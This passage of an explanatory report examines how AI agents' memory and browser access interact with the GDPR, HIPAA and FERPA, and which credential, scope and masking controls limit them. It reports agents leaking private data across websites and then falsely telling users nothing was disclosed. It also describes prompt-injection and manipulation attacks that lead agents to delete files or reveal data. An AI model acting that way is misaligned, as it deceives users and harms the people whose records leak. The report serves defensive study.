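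The agent then saves the note "takes lithium". By the reasoning in *Digi*, the note is another copy that needs its own deletion date under the GDPR. HIPAA is less clear, because its definition of "use" covers examining, applying and sharing information but doesn't mention storing it. The note is still electronic PHI, so the hospital has to secure it.

When the woman needs a hearing test, the software puts the note back in the context window. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard clearly applies, because the hospital is using information about her psychiatric medication to book an appointment that doesn't depend on it, and the treatment exception doesn't cover the hospital's own uses. The GDPR's minimisation principle leads to the same result. Limiting the scheduling tool to six fields doesn't prevent this use if the software's memory supplies the medication anyway.

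The model may then infer that she has bipolar disorder. This inference is new health data under the GDPR, and it may be wrong, since doctors also prescribe lithium for severe depression. Suppose the agent tells the hearing clinic, "Bipolar patient, please allow extra time." If the clinic is a separate provider and the message is for treatment, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't apply to the disclosure. The hospital's violation would be the earlier step of recalling the note, which nobody at the clinic can see. The GDPR has no such exemption, so it would limit the message as well as the recall.

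FERPA doesn't cover this patient, but it would probably apply if a college's agent saved the same fact from a student's request for extra exam time. A note saved to the student's profile would be an education record. If the agent recalled the note while helping a careers adviser book a room, it would give her information in which she has no legitimate educational interest. None of the three laws mentions agent memory, so these conclusions are inferences.

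### Keeping data for a purpose nobody knows yet

"To help with future requests" is hardly a more specific purpose than "assist the user", so it probably wouldn't justify saving a memory under the GDPR. The hospital could save the lithium note until the neurologist replies, because finishing the referral is a specific purpose. Using the note for a hearing test would be a new purpose that has to pass the GDPR's compatibility test, and the hospital can't assess compatibility in advance for every task that might come up.

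A hospital also can't set a sensible retention period for a note without a purpose. Software can apply a rule such as "delete when the referral closes." A fixed period, such as 90 days, is easier to administer but could delete the note before the neurologist replies or keep it for months afterwards. In the US, state laws often require hospitals to keep medical records for years. If a doctor relied on the agent's note when treating the woman, the note may be part of her medical record, and automatic deletion could break those laws. The safest approach is to write anything that affects care into the chart and let the agent's copy expire.

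#### Access and correction

HIPAA gives patients a right to see and request amendments to records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, so an agent's memory that shapes their care is probably covered. The GDPR's right of access is wider and covers any personal data the hospital holds about a patient, including a memory that nobody has used. FERPA's rights to inspect and correct apply only if the memory is an education record.

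A hospital should answer an access request by exporting the agent's memory store, not by asking the agent what it remembers. Goel and colleagues tested the second approach on five memory systems in 320 scenarios, scoring each answer for completeness, accuracy and whether it gave the source of the memories. The systems scored between 66% and 84%.

Correction worked much worse. If the woman stops taking lithium and her doctor updates the chart, the agent's memory stays wrong until it is updated too. In Goel and colleagues' test, no system carried out more than 4% of requested edits. The standard was strict, because the agent also had to update facts that depended on the corrected one and stop mentioning the old version. But a patient would reasonably expect both. An agent that says she takes lithium and also that she has stopped could mislead a pharmacist.

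### Erasing what the agent derived

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its purpose. A hospital can usually refuse to erase a medical record because other laws require it to keep the record. That reason is much weaker for the extra copy an agent keeps between sessions. HIPAA has no general right to erasure, and FERPA gives a right to seek correction instead.

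*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget changed nothing in most of the memory systems it tested. One simple system stored the request like any other message, so "forget that I take lithium" would become another record of the lithium. LangMem sometimes deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. In Goel and colleagues' test, MilaMem erased 47% of the facts that users asked it to forget, Letta 19% and the other three systems none. Mem0's zero partly reflects the test, because Mem0 can delete a record by its number but the test's connection to it didn't offer that function.

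A summary can preserve information even after the software deletes the original record. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent invented codes, let the software summarise the conversations and then deleted the original messages. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B revealed the code in about two thirds of cases. It never produced the code in matching runs where the agent hadn't received it, so the answers weren't guesses. When the memory held only the separate parts of a code and a rule for joining them, three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

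Saleh and colleagues then had the software record which messages each summary came from. When someone deleted a message, the software also deleted the summaries based on it and rebuilt them from the remaining messages. This prevented every recovery of deleted information in the tested cases. The method depends on a complete record of sources, which a hospital can keep from the start but would struggle to reconstruct later. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, points out that a summary merged from several conversations may not identify the source of each fact. The software then can't reliably remove one patient's detail and may have to discard the whole summary.

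A summary that still says the woman takes lithium is personal data about her, no matter how the agent produced it. It is less clear whether erasure must extend to other records from which someone could work the fact out. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Let *D* be the messages that state a secret, and let each *S* be a smallest set of other messages that together imply it. Deleting a set of messages *X* removes the secret only if

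*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

*X* has to contain every message that states the secret and at least one message from each set that implies it. The average secret had about 16 such sets, but deleting three well-chosen messages was enough to remove at least one message from each.

After the researchers deleted only the messages that stated a secret, the agents usually answered fewer questions about it. But a model given all the remaining messages relevant to each secret still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. Having a model choose ten more messages to delete left 39% to 76% recoverable, because the search often missed the messages that needed deleting. An agent that can't answer a question about a deleted fact may have failed to find evidence that remains in the store, so the hospital should inspect the store as well as question the agent.

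Zhang and colleagues' standard is probably stricter than the GDPR's. A hospital may have good reasons to keep the woman's blood tests and appointments even though a doctor could guess her medication from them, but the agent doesn't need to keep a second copy of either in its memory.

Hospitals also need to check for copies outside the memory store. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows one agent across its search index, tools, long-term memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy. A supplier's test of its "delete" button therefore doesn't show that the data has been erased from the whole system.

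### How products divide and limit memory

Some products now separate memories by subject. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it gave health conversations their own memory, which ordinary chats can't use. Health conversations can still draw on ordinary chats. This suits people managing their own health, but a hospital would need finer divisions because nearly all the data its agent handles is health data.

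Keeping a separate memory for each project is closer to what an institution needs. ChatGPT lets users create projects whose conversations can't draw on memories from outside the project, and Anthropic gives each Claude project its own memory. A hospital could use one project for referrals and another for scheduling, so the lithium note would stay in the referrals project. But that project would still hold many patients' details together, and a clerk who does both jobs in one project removes the separation.

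According to Liu, several frameworks for building agents similarly separate memory by user, agent, session or a label that the developer chooses. Separating it by user isn't always enough, because a doctor may speak to the agent both alone and in a meeting, where facts from the private conversation shouldn't appear. Liu proposes checking who is present before the agent recalls anything.

Anthropic's Enterprise plan also lets an administrator turn memory off for the whole organisation. This is the easiest setting to audit, and a hospital that hasn't decided what its agent should remember has little reason to choose any other. Jarin and colleagues found that memory was on by default in nearly all the consumer products they considered, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement for data protection by default.

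Enterprise plans from both companies let administrators set how long the product keeps conversations. A hospital should check whether that period also covers the facts and summaries saved from those conversations. It should check again after updates, since Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features during Jarin and colleagues' study.

Some tools filter what the agent saves. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which a language model applied to each new entry. The filter reduced the share of forbidden facts the system could recall from up to 100% to at most 16%, but the system also lost 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. Such a filter is useful as a second barrier but too unreliable to be the only one.

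### Is memory worth it?

The strongest argument for memory is continuity of care. Patients dislike repeating their history to every new person, and a forgotten detail can hurt them. If the woman later needs a strong painkiller, an agent that remembers that she takes lithium could warn her doctor, because some common anti-inflammatory drugs raise lithium to dangerous levels. An agent with memory can also avoid opening the same chart ten times for one referral.

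Goel and colleagues' results partly support this case. On tests about facts from earlier conversations, every memory system scored at least 14 percentage points higher than an agent with no memory. In their privacy test, judges rated 34% of messages as helpful without memory and 75% to 95% with it. But the agents in those tests had no other source for the facts, whereas a hospital's agent has the patient's chart.

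The chart already provides continuity, and in most respects it does so better than an agent's memory. Clinicians maintain it, patients can ask to correct it, and its software logs each access. A fresh search for drug interactions would find the lithium and show whether she still takes it. Memory is weak at tracking such changes. In a test of whether agents noticed that a remembered fact had become outdated, the systems passed between 36% and 70% of the checks. Using a memory instead of the chart reduces the number of lookups but not the use of PHI, and that use may not appear in the chart's access log.

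Memory of how to do the work raises fewer objections. An agent could remember that the neurology clinic rejects referrals without a medication list, which is useful and includes no patient information. There is little evidence that such memory helps. When Goel and colleagues tested whether agents could use experience from earlier tasks, no memory system improved accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. But their tasks were software function calls and mathematics and science questions, and experience may help more with hospital paperwork.

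The chart also may not record the status of an unfinished task. If the neurologist takes three weeks to reply, the agent has to remember whom it asked and what it still needs. The hospital can justify a memory for that purpose and delete it when the referral closes. The memory could link to the medication entry in the chart instead of copying the word "lithium", so the agent reads the current version only when the referral requires it.

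## What happens when an agent can see a user's other browser tabs?

An institution can limit the tools and memory of an agent it sets up itself. It has much less control over an agent in an employee's browser, which may be able to read any page the employee can open, including the patient record system and her private email. Such agents come as separate browsers, as features of Chrome and Edge, and as extensions that users can add themselves.

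### How a browser agent reads

A browser agent can read a page's structure, take a screenshot of the page, or do both. The structure is the document object model (DOM), which the browser builds from the page's code. It contains the text, links and form fields, including those the user would have to scroll down to see. Many agents also use the accessibility tree, a simpler outline that browsers produce for screen readers. Of the three agents tested in *GapLeak*, BrowserUse and Agent-E read both, while DoBrowser reads the DOM of the tab the user is viewing. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

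Neither method selects only the fields a task needs. A patient's page in a hospital system shows whatever its designers thought a nurse might want, and all of it can enter the context window even when the agent needs only a phone number.

The agent often works inside the user's logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes the extension as a way for the Codex agent to use sites that need a login, such as Gmail and internal tools. Those sites have already checked who the user is, so the agent needs no password. Anthropic also offers a connection to the password manager 1Password, which can log in for the agent without revealing the password to it, but this doesn't protect the records in the account.

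Some products read several tabs at once. Google's *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available* (2025) describes sharing the tab the user is viewing, plus up to ten others that the user selects. Microsoft's *Edge for Business* advertises answers drawn from up to 30 open tabs. Someone with 30 tabs open probably doesn't remember what is in all of them. Browsing history covers even more, because it includes pages the user closed weeks ago.

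### Why the wall between websites doesn't stop an agent

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in its address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

*o*(*w*) = (scheme(*w*), host(*w*), port(*w*)).

A script, which is code that runs in a web page, may read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin. A script on a shopping site therefore can't read the webmail in the next tab, even if the user is logged in to both.

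The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people. A registrar may copy a name from one tab to another because she knows what she is moving and where. An agent working for her isn't a script on either page, so the browser doesn't check its origin, and what it read on the first page is still in its context when it types on the second. The registrar authorised the task, but she may not have authorised the agent to move every piece of data it moves.

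Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six models, mostly on invented pages. They found that the browsers often moved data between origins, even when nobody was attacking them. In one example, a page displays another site's content in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. The agent summarises everything it sees, which gives the outer site information that its own scripts could not have read.

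Their remedy is to label data with its origin, keep the label when the model rewrites the data, and ask the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. This cut violations in the test to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. It may work less well for a registrar who moves data between systems all day, because she could start approving every request without reading it, as hospital staff did with override warnings. The labels also wouldn't stop an agent from putting one student's details in another student's letter if both files are in the same system and so have the same origin.

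An agent can also disclose something through its choices, without typing it. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that read private information on one website and then acted on another, again with no attack. In one example, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route on the second site in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had asked them to withhold it and another option would have kept it private. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final answer told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information, so an institution can't check for leaks by asking the agent.

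An agent may also treat text on a website as instructions, including instructions to reveal what it saw elsewhere. Anthropic reports that known attack techniques succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude in Chrome, and warns that new ones could succeed. The safety of a record in one tab therefore depends partly on the websites open in other tabs, which the institution may know nothing about.

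### One form and three open tabs

Suppose a registrar at a US college has three tabs open: a student's disability file, her own personal email and a testing centre's public website. She asks her browser agent to fill in the centre's booking form, which needs the student's name, the exam date and whether he gets extra time. The file also shows that he has epilepsy, and her inbox contains a message from her divorce lawyer. The agent reads all open tabs, and its supplier hosts the model.

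| Step | What enters the context window | Who receives it | What disclosure it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the form | The blank fields and the text around them | The supplier | None about the student |
| The agent reads the disability file | The student's name, extra time, epilepsy and anything else on the page | The supplier | A disclosure of education records by the college |
| The agent reads the email | Senders, subject lines and any open message | The supplier | A disclosure by the registrar, partly of other people's information |
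| The agent fills in the form | The answers it has written | The testing centre and the supplier | Another disclosure of education records by the college |
| The software saves the session | Possibly all of the above | The supplier, and any device on which the registrar opens her history | Further storage, perhaps outside the college's control |

An extension that the registrar installed herself almost certainly fails FERPA's school official test, because the college doesn't control it. Sending details to the testing centre needs its own justification, such as the student's written consent. HIPAA generally wouldn't apply, since its definition of PHI excludes education records covered by FERPA. At the Dublin university, the GDPR's extra conditions for health data would apply to the mention of epilepsy. These are inferences about how the rules apply to open tabs.

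The form's design affects how much information reaches the testing centre. If it has a free-text box for "reason for extra time", the agent may well write "epilepsy". Even ticking "medical" instead of "other" reveals some health information. The registrar may intend to check the answers before submitting them, but scripts on the testing centre's page can read each field as soon as the agent fills it in.

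### What browser assistants sent in 2024

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examined what suppliers receive from ten AI extensions for Chrome: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and one called Copilot. The researchers used each extension on ten public and ten private websites, asking it to summarise a page and then answer a question about it, while they intercepted the laptop's internet traffic. The private sites, which they logged in to with their own accounts, included a university health portal, the learning system Canvas, webmail and a US tax refund page.

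Nine of the ten extensions sent requests to their own servers, and the other sent them directly to ChatGPT. Several collected medical records from the health portal and grades from Canvas. Harpa collected the full DOM on all 20 sites, although its Chrome Web Store page stated "we do not collect or sell userdata". Only Merlin captured what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax site. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics.

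However, the audit found that none of the extensions passively monitored scrolling or clicking, although Sider and Copilot automatically answered queries typed into a search engine. When asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to its server, which fetched the page itself and so couldn't access anything behind a login. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website.

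To test for profiling, the researchers invented a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. They revealed these traits through searches, browsing or page summaries, then asked the extensions yes-or-no questions about him. After the searches, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider had picked up all five traits and personalised their answers even in a new tab.

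The evidence of profiling from browsing alone is much weaker. After the browsing test, Monica and Sider correctly answered that the test user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports. But they had given the same answers in a control test that revealed nothing about him, so those answers could have been guesses.

Vekaria and colleagues call the collection of medical and academic records a clear violation of HIPAA and FERPA. Their experiments don't show this, because the researchers opened their own records, and neither law stops patients or students from giving their own information to a company. If a nurse had used the same extension on a patient's record, the hospital could have had a serious HIPAA problem.

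The researchers did this work in late 2024, according to *Cheating beyond ChatGPT*, before agentic browsers were widely used, so the results for individual products are out of date. The biggest change since then is that agents now act on websites as well as answer questions about them, so data can reach other sites in addition to the supplier. The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues and in *AgentTell* measure that newer risk. They don't show what a hospital's own supplier receives today, which the hospital could check by repeating the 2024 traffic test with invented patients.

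### What suppliers now document

The main suppliers let administrators restrict browser agents, but the default settings vary. A Microsoft Edge policy controls whether Copilot's side panel can read pages for people using work accounts. If the administrator leaves it unset, access is on outside the EU and off inside it, so a US college starts with more exposure than a German one. Users can then change the setting. Copilot can't read pages protected by data loss prevention policies, which restrict where sensitive content can go. Microsoft notes that turning on Copilot Mode also turns on the other settings beside it, so administrators should check those too.

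Google offers lists of allowed and blocked sites for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. Google's documentation is inconsistent about who can use it. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* tells administrators that it isn't available to managed users, while Google Cloud says eligible Workspace customers can now turn it on by policy. Microsoft's agentic browsing was in limited preview in May 2026, according to its *New in Edge for Business* (2026).

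Claude in Chrome is on by default on the Team plan and off by default on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic advises administrators to start with a restrictive list of allowed sites. Such a list keeps the agent out of the registrar's email, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads on an allowed site, such as the student information system.

#### Browsing history as memory

Browsing history can preserve information that nobody decided to record. A page title such as "Disability services: appeal by J. Smith" reveals a good deal even without the page's content. Google says in *Use AI to search & ask about your tabs* that it keeps temporary screenshots only for the session, but keeps the titles and addresses of tabs added to a conversation for several months.

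OpenAI rates access to browsing history as an "Elevated Risk". The history can contain internal addresses, search terms and activity from the user's other signed-in devices, so an agent helping with a work task could read what an employee searched for at home. Codex prompts the user for permission each time before using the history, and users can't grant permanent permission.

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, kept "browser memories" separate from ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* explains that users could hide a page from ChatGPT, which also kept the page out of browser memories. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and directed users to the company's desktop app and Chrome extension. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that deleting chats doesn't delete browser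 memories, and that users shouldn't assume uninstalling Atlas does either. A college whose staff opened student records in Atlas may still need to ask OpenAI to delete any browser memories of those records.

Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture* reports that Computer History, a feature announced in August 2026, records what people do in the apps and websites they choose, so that ChatGPT can use it as context. The feature doesn't take screenshots. An administrator must turn it on, and each employee then decides whether to use it. OpenAI doesn't currently offer it in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

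Microsoft also plans a daily briefing that draws on browser history. It has reportedly paused a separate AI history search in Edge, but TechRepublic's *Microsoft Edge AI History Search Raises New Privacy Questions for IT Teams* (2026) reports that the administrator policy for it is still in Microsoft's catalogue. An institution that doesn't want the search feature can set the policy now in case the feature returns.

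### A contract may not cover the browser

A hospital's business associate agreement with an AI supplier may not cover the supplier's browser agent. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome off by default for organisations that have enabled its HIPAA settings. An administrator can turn it on and choose which sites it may open, but the agreement still doesn't cover it, and Anthropic advises against using it on pages with regulated data. When Google made Gemini in Chrome generally available in October 2025, it blocked the feature for customers that had signed its HIPAA agreement. Blocking is safer for a hospital, because an administrator may not realise that the contract excludes a feature they can switch on.

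OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned business customers that the company's Enterprise terms on retention and deletion might not apply to browser memories or agent activity.

Whether a data agreement covers an agent can depend on the user's account as well as the product. LeTourneau University's *Guide to AI Tools at LETU* tells staff that its data agreements for Claude cover the university's Claude Teams workspace, which they need approval to join. Those agreements don't cover an employee who uses a personal account in the same browser.

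Students' own browsers are even harder for a college to control. A course page that a student shows to her agent may contain her classmates' names and posts, and the college's contract with its AI supplier doesn't cover an agent she chose herself.

### Should institutions block browser agents or manage them?

In February 2026, Mid Sweden University banned Atlas, Comet (from Perplexity) and Dia (from The Browser Company), including on private devices used for work through the university's network or cloud services. According to its *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026), these browsers get the same access as the user. The university was worried about unauthorised disclosure, manipulation by malicious websites, and transfers of data outside the EU without enough control, and it judged these risks incompatible with its duties under the GDPR.

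Several US institutions reached similar conclusions. Plymouth-Canton Community Schools told teachers and students not to use AI browsers for school business, partly because it believes these browsers are designed to "remember" the content of every page. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that agents can reach data protected by FERPA and HIPAA, and that campus IT departments may block their installation on university machines. Bridgewater State University doesn't approve or support Comet, but its *How to Adjust Perplexity Comet Browser Settings for BSU Security* tells people who install it anyway not to import data from their existing browsers.

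The case for blocking is that an institution can't show that it limits access to records if it doesn't know which agents are reading them. There is also no proven defence that would make access safe. Hurley (2025), in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy*, reports one AI professional's view that the right defence doesn't exist yet.

A ban on named browsers soon becomes outdated, though. Atlas closed six months after Mid Sweden University banned it, and Chrome and Edge now offer many of the same functions. For this reason, Menlo Security's *How to Secure AI Agents in Clinical Environments* argues that blocking Atlas or Comet "misses the point", and that hospitals should apply a clinician's access controls and logging to her agent. Menlo sells browser security, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it is right that the exposure has moved into ordinary browsers. But its proposed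 controls may be too loose, because clinicians can often see much more data than one task requires.

Hospitals can also give staff a better alternative. UTMB Health (2026), a Texas academic health system, added AI web search to its HIPAA-compliant systems because staff had been leaving those systems to look up guidelines and safety notices in consumer browsers. Staff can now search the web without giving an agent access to their open tabs. USA Health, in Alabama, blocks uploads of apparent PHI to AI services from its own machines. The block doesn't cover employees' own phones and laptops, and USA Health reminds staff that they remain responsible for protecting patients.

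#### What learning systems can detect

Colleges have also asked the makers of learning management systems to keep AI agents out, mainly because students use agents to cheat. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) urges Instructure, which makes Canvas, to develop tools that detect and block agents. Foothill College wants Canvas to stop outside agents from logging in to student accounts and to give administrators a way to monitor agents' activity.

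Anthology, which makes the rival system Blackboard, says this isn't possible with current technology. Its statement, quoted in The Cheat Sheet's *LMS Says It Cannot Help You Stop AI Agents*, says agents "look identical to normal student activity" because they click buttons and fill in forms in the student's own session. Anthology also says no maker of a learning system can reliably detect an agent, let alone block one. Its *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* advises institutions to consider changing how they teach instead.

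If Anthology is right, agents are a privacy problem as well as a cheating problem, because a professor's agent would be as hard to tell from the professor as a student's agent is from the student. The college then couldn't rely on the learning system to keep agents out of the gradebook, and would have to control the browsers and accounts its staff use.

For staff who handle records, the best policy at present is probably to block browser agents from the record systems unless the institution's contract covers them, and to approve an agent for other work. Mid Sweden University allows something close to this, since its ban exempts approved AI services where the user chooses what to enter. Anthropic similarly suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The registrar could keep the disability file in a managed browser without an agent, open the booking form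 in another profile, and type in the student's name, the date and "extra time" herself.

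## Which technical controls can hold an agent to its purpose?

Separate browser profiles and lists of allowed sites keep an agent out of whole systems. Inside a system the agent has to use, a hospital or school needs finer controls to separate the data for one task from the rest.

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "read only what this task requires". It helps, but in *PrivacyPeek* a similar instruction left more than half of the over-reading in place. The model may misread the instruction or give more weight to other text in its context window, including text that an outsider planted to misdirect the agent (prompt injection). When the database itself withholds a field, that restriction applies regardless of what the model has read.

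*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured the effect of limiting an agent's credentials to its task. Agents built on five small models carried out 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and the material they read contained hostile instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a report whose text tells the agent to delete the file. Each time a model chose an action, the software sent the identical request to the service under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of these under the broad credential (8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model) and none under the task-limited credentials.

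The limits never blocked a permitted request and added little delay. A request took about 2 milliseconds with or without them, or 14 to 24 milliseconds if the service consulted a separate policy program. After a refusal, the agents continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending mostly on the model, though the experiment didn't measure whether they finished the task. In a smaller test on six tasks from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with limited ones. The agents completed few tasks either way, in 5 and 6 runs out of 24.

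Current models are much stronger than these five and may choose fewer harmful actions, but the service's refusal doesn't depend on the model. More importantly, a researcher wrote the limits for each task by hand, so the experiment shows that a service can enforce a correct limit, but not that an institution can work one out.

Kochar and colleagues list three problems that make it hard to hold an agent to its purpose: unclear requests, data that mix in the context window, and tools with excess permissions. No single control solves all three. If a nurse asks an agent to tell a patient's family doctor whether the patient's diabetes is under control, the agent needs to read and send two blood test results. The hospital can limit the data at several points in that process.

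### Whose credential does the agent use?

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it. Letting the agent use the nurse's login would mean sharing credentials, which the post calls "a bad idea in all contexts" because the organisation can no longer tell who did what.

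OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to someone's account, already supports much of this. The agent presents an access token with each request. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes two useful extensions. Token exchange can produce a token that identifies both the nurse and the agent acting for her. Resource indicators restrict a token to a particular service, so a token for the laboratory system can't be used to access the billing system.

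The agent's permissions should be the overlap of three sets:

permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task allows

The nurse may open the record of every patient on her ward. The messaging agent may read laboratory results and write to doctors. The task concerns one patient, so the overlap of all three limits is that patient's laboratory results and a message to that patient's doctor. If the hospital checked only the nurse's permissions, the agent could open every record on the ward. If it checked only the agent's, a receptionist who can't see laboratory results could get them by asking the agent.

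The credential should also expire when the task ends, but OAuth tokens expire after a set time. A hospital can approximate this by issuing tokens that last a few minutes and revoking them when the agent finishes. Revocation alone may not be enough, because some services check a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Short lifetimes needn't delay long tasks. An agent waiting three weeks for a neurologist's reply needs no access until the reply arrives, when the software can issue a new token.

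NIST also recommends protection against stolen tokens, such as binding a token to a cryptographic key that the agent holds. This is worth having, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading too much with its own token. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the plain task limits had already reduced harmful actions to zero.

When one agent passes work to another, NIST wants the permissions to narrow at each step. It is wary of asking a person to approve every new permission instead, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" automatically. Kochar and colleagues built a prototype that asks less often. It compares each tool call with a record of the kinds of tools the user accepted at sign-up, and keeps new kinds off until the user approves them. For example, it would make this check after a software update gave an office assistant an email tool and a tool that tracks the user's behaviour.

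NIST hasn't yet produced a practice guide for agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and Booth (2026) followed in October with a post called *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

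NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still lists a draft project description as a future step. The initial project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a hospital decide how to treat requests from an agent it doesn't know.

### What a SMART on FHIR scope can limit

A token's scopes are short strings, and the main standard for them in health records is SMART on FHIR. FHIR divides a chart into types of record, and SMART defines scopes for each type. The nurse's agent might receive the scope `patient/Observation.rs`.

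| Part of the scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `patient/` | Access to one patient, whom the user or the hospital's software has selected |
| `Observation` | One type of record, which includes test results, vital signs and survey answers |
| `r` | Reading a record whose identifier the agent has |
| `s` | Searching for records of this type |

The string contains no `c`, `u` or `d`, so the agent can't create, update or delete anything. The prefix matters most, because if a developer writes `user/` instead of `patient/`, the agent can search the observations of every patient the nurse may see.

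Even the narrower scope covers more than the two results, because observations also include smoking status and answers to depression questionnaires. Version 2 of the standard allows a filter at the end of the scope, such as `?category=laboratory`, although the filter usually takes a longer form that also identifies the coding system. This filter removes the questionnaire answers but leaves every laboratory result, including HIV tests. The standard also allows filters for particular tests, but a hospital's server may not support them.

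A scope also can't select fields within a record. If the agent needs the Patient record to find the family doctor's name, it also gets the patient's address, phone number and date of birth, unless other software removes them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other things that OAuth scopes such as `files.read` leave out, including the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients and a limit on the number of calls. So the nurse's agent could use the same scope to send the family doctor an update or to answer a life insurer.

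Schools have fewer technical controls available. OneRoster, a standard for exchanging class lists and grades, has a useful separate scope for demographic data, but a scope for grades doesn't limit an adviser's agent to the students she advises.

#### Can a narrower scope solve the problem?

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that OAuth scopes can't hold an agent to its purpose. A bank can define a scope that permits transfers, but it can't define one for every amount and recipient, so a scope can't limit an agent to sending $100 to Bob. Some values also aren't known until the task is under way, such as the amount when a user asks to pay a quarter of her bank balance.

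Their alternative, PAuth, has each server derive from the user's request the calls it should receive. A language model translates the request into a formal specification once, and ordinary software then checks every call against it. Servers sign the values they return so that the agent can't alter them on the way to another server. If a call doesn't match, the server asks the user. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that deviated from them.

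These results are impressive, but the researchers assume that the request is unambiguous. "Tell the family doctor how the diabetes is going" could mean two results or a year's worth, perhaps with kidney tests. PAuth is therefore good at holding an agent to a clear request but doesn't help much in deciding what an unclear one requires. It also gives the request to each server involved, so an outside laboratory could learn why the nurse wants the results.

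The objection to narrower scopes is weaker for routine hospital work, because the hospital knows the patient and the relevant tests before the agent starts. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include these details in the authorisation. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would need its own authorisation, so users would again have to approve everything. But the hospital's software could fill in a template for each common task, so that the nurse would have nothing to approve.

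### Masking fields and choosing data

Masking software between the database and the model can remove a field, make it less precise (an age instead of a date of birth) or replace it with a placeholder. The agent could draft a message about "Patient 1", and the messaging tool could insert the real name after the model has finished. Masking is the most reliable way to stop data from mixing in the context window, because the model never receives the original values.

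How much masking impairs a task depends on whether the task needs the masked details. The effect was large for one of the memory systems in the MemJoin tests, but hiding a patient's address should not affect a message about blood sugar. Masking works badly on free text, because software can delete a name from a doctor's note and still leave an identifying phrase such as "the mayor's husband". A fixed mask also can't adapt to an unusual patient, such as the man with a pacemaker who needs a scan.

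A data-selection filter uses a second model to choose which data the agent receives for each task. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google studied an agent that talks to outsiders on a user's behalf. An outsider could invent a situation that made revealing private details seem proper. One such message to an agent based on Gemini Ultra reduced the share of data it protected from 94% to 45%. The researchers then split the work between two models. The first saw the user's data and the task, but not the outsider's messages, and selected only the data needed for the task. The second talked to the outsider and had access only to that selection. This design protected 97% of the data under the same attack.

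The separation is still a good idea, even though the model is long out of date, because an outsider can't persuade a model to reveal data it doesn't have. Kochar and colleagues describe a later firewall design that also makes the user's data less specific before it leaves and forces incoming messages into a fixed structure for the task. A booking agent might learn that a patient needs "a morning slot with step-free access" without seeing the patient's calendar or diagnosis. They consider interceptors, which are control points that inspect, change or block traffic under the Model Context Protocol, a natural place for such filters.

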